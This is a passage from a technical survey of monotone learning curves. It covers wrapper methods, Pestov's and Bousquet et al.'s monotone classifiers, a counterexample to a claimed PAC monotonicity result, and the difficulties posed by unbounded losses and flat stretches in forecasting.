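As the data grow, the wrapped learner's risk approaches or falls below the base learner's lowest risk at any sample size up to n. In the least-squares example with 100 features, a procedure that matched this minimum exactly would replace the peak with a flat stretch at an excess risk of about 0.76. Averaging over many subsets lowers the risk further, and with the best subset size it would match ridge regression with a tuned penalty, as described earlier.

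The method covers the squared loss, which has no upper limit. A candidate trained near the peak can therefore have an enormous risk that no validation set can estimate accurately in absolute terms. Patil and colleagues address this by bounding the relative error of each estimate. The estimate for a bad candidate may be off by a large amount but only by a small percentage, so the method still selects a good candidate over it.

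The guarantee applies in the limit of large samples. In the paper's main examples, the number of features grows in proportion to n, but the general result does not require this. The guarantee assumes that the base learner's risk settles on a fixed curve as the samples grow, and that extreme values in the data are not too common. It does not require the true relationship to be linear. If the procedure averages several subsets, the guarantee is only that the risk stays below a monotone curve, although the risk itself also looked monotone in the paper's simulations. A "one-step" variant adds a second fit, as in boosting, and can lower the risk further.

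The repair works better for peaks than for some dips, because the smallest subset in the paper's standard grid grows with n. The nearest-centroid classifier in the earlier dipping example does best with one example per class, a size the grid would eventually leave out. For someone who suspects a dip, it would help to keep a few very small sizes in the grid.

### Can a consistent classifier be monotone?

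None of these wrappers is exactly monotone in expectation at every n and for every distribution. In their 1996 textbook, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no classifier could be both monotone in this sense and universally consistent (consistent for every distribution). Their evidence was that several familiar methods are not monotone. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule does worse with two examples than with one on some distributions.

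*A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2022) disproved the conjecture for two-class problems. The rule divides the inputs into cells and labels each cell by a majority vote of its training examples. If the cells are fixed, adding examples never raises the expected error. But a consistent rule has to split its cells as the data grow, and splitting can raise the expected error.

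Suppose that 5% of the examples in a cell have label 1. A majority vote among three of them gives an expected error of 0.0565. If the cell is split into equal halves, one with 10% of its examples labelled 1 and the other with none, and each half gets three votes, the expected error rises to 0.0612, although the sample has doubled. The best label is 0 in both halves, so the split does not reduce the lowest achievable error. But a wrong majority is about four times as likely in the first half as in the whole cell, because it requires at least two examples with the rarer label, and that label is now twice as common.

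This kind of harm occurs only when nearly all of a cell's labels are the same. Pestov's rule therefore splits a cell only when its observed labels are sufficiently mixed. It divides the stream of examples into blocks, using one block to test which cells to split and the next to supply new votes for the updated cells. The test can still approve a bad split by chance, but when only a tiny share p of a cell's labels are 1, the probability of this is proportional to a high power of p. With long enough blocks, that probability is smaller than the improvement from the additional votes, so the expected error does not rise.

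Pestov's rule shows that such a learner exists, but the rule is impractical and leaves a lot of data unused. Each new set of labels comes from the latest block alone, the classifier does not change between updates, and the blocks have to grow quickly.

In *Monotone Learning*, Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) found a general transformation that turns a base classifier into a monotone one with similar performance, for any number of classes. It also keeps a current predictor and replaces it only when a candidate has a smaller error, but it regularises both first. A plain test is not enough because, when the current predictor is already the best possible, any chance of switching raises the expected error. Gains on other training sets have to outweigh these losses on every distribution.

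Bousquet and colleagues also bound the error of the transformed learner uniformly over distributions. They use this bound to show that every class of predictors that is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable has a monotone PAC learner. A class is PAC learnable if some learner gets close to the best predictor in the class with high probability, from a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution. For classification, then, monotonicity is compatible with both consistency and PAC guarantees.

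### A broader claim about PAC learning

Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, make the stronger claim that ordinary empirical risk minimisation is monotone without a wrapper if the class is finite or has a finite VC dimension. In their proof, they take a standard bound on the probability of a large error, treat it as if it were the distribution of the error, and show that this distribution moves towards smaller errors as n grows.

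This proves that the worst-case bound is monotone, but the actual risk can rise while staying below it. Two classifiers are enough for a counterexample. One always answers 0 and the other always answers 1. The true label is 1 with probability 0.6, and the learner picks the classifier with fewer training mistakes, choosing the one that answers 0 in a tie.

| n | Chance of choosing 1 | Expected error |
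|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.528 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.505 |

The class is finite and has a VC dimension of 1, yet the error rises at every even n shown, because ties can occur only when n is even. Li and colleagues also ran experiments on three simple problems. On one, learning logical formulas, the average error fell in 96% of steps, which doesn't support a guarantee that the error never rises.

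### Regression and unbounded losses

No equally general result exists for regression. Tuned ridge regression and maximum likelihood are monotone in the special cases described earlier, and Patil and colleagues' procedure covers the squared loss in the limit. Mhammedi leaves unbounded losses open. According to Loog and Viering, Bousquet and colleagues also asked about general losses but suspected that the answer would have to be restricted to bounded losses.

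A validation test can fail here because it can miss a rare input with a very large loss. Suppose a new predictor is slightly better on almost every input but has an additional loss of one million on one input in 10,000. Its expected loss is about 100 higher. A validation set of 2,700 examples misses the rare input about 76% of the time, and the new predictor then scores better on the test. If the loss were between 0 and 1, the rare input could add at most 0.0001 to the expected loss.

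If the outputs have known bounds, clipping the predictions to the same bounds also bounds the squared loss. Mhammedi's wrapper then applies after rescaling, provided its other conditions hold.

### Flat stretches and forecasts

A wrapper replaces each rise with a flat stretch, so a wrapped curve can be monotone without being convex. In the least-squares example, the flat stretch under an ideal wrapper lasts until about n = 134, and then the curve drops steeply. This curve is still ill-behaved by the definition used here, and it causes the same problems as a phase transition. Progressive sampling would stop on the flat stretch. A formula fitted to anchors at 64, 91 and 128 would predict about 0.76 at n = 2,000, nearly 60 times the true value of 0.013.

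The wrapper also hides useful evidence that the learner has passed a peak and is recovering. At the same three anchors, the unwrapped excess risk is 0.82, 2.9 and 0.93.

With a real wrapper, a flat stretch has more possible causes. The learner may have stopped improving, it may be getting worse, or it may be improving by less than the validation set can detect. An engineer can tell these apart by recording the error of every predictor, including the rejected ones. The wrapper then selects which predictor to deploy, and forecasts can use the learner's own curve.
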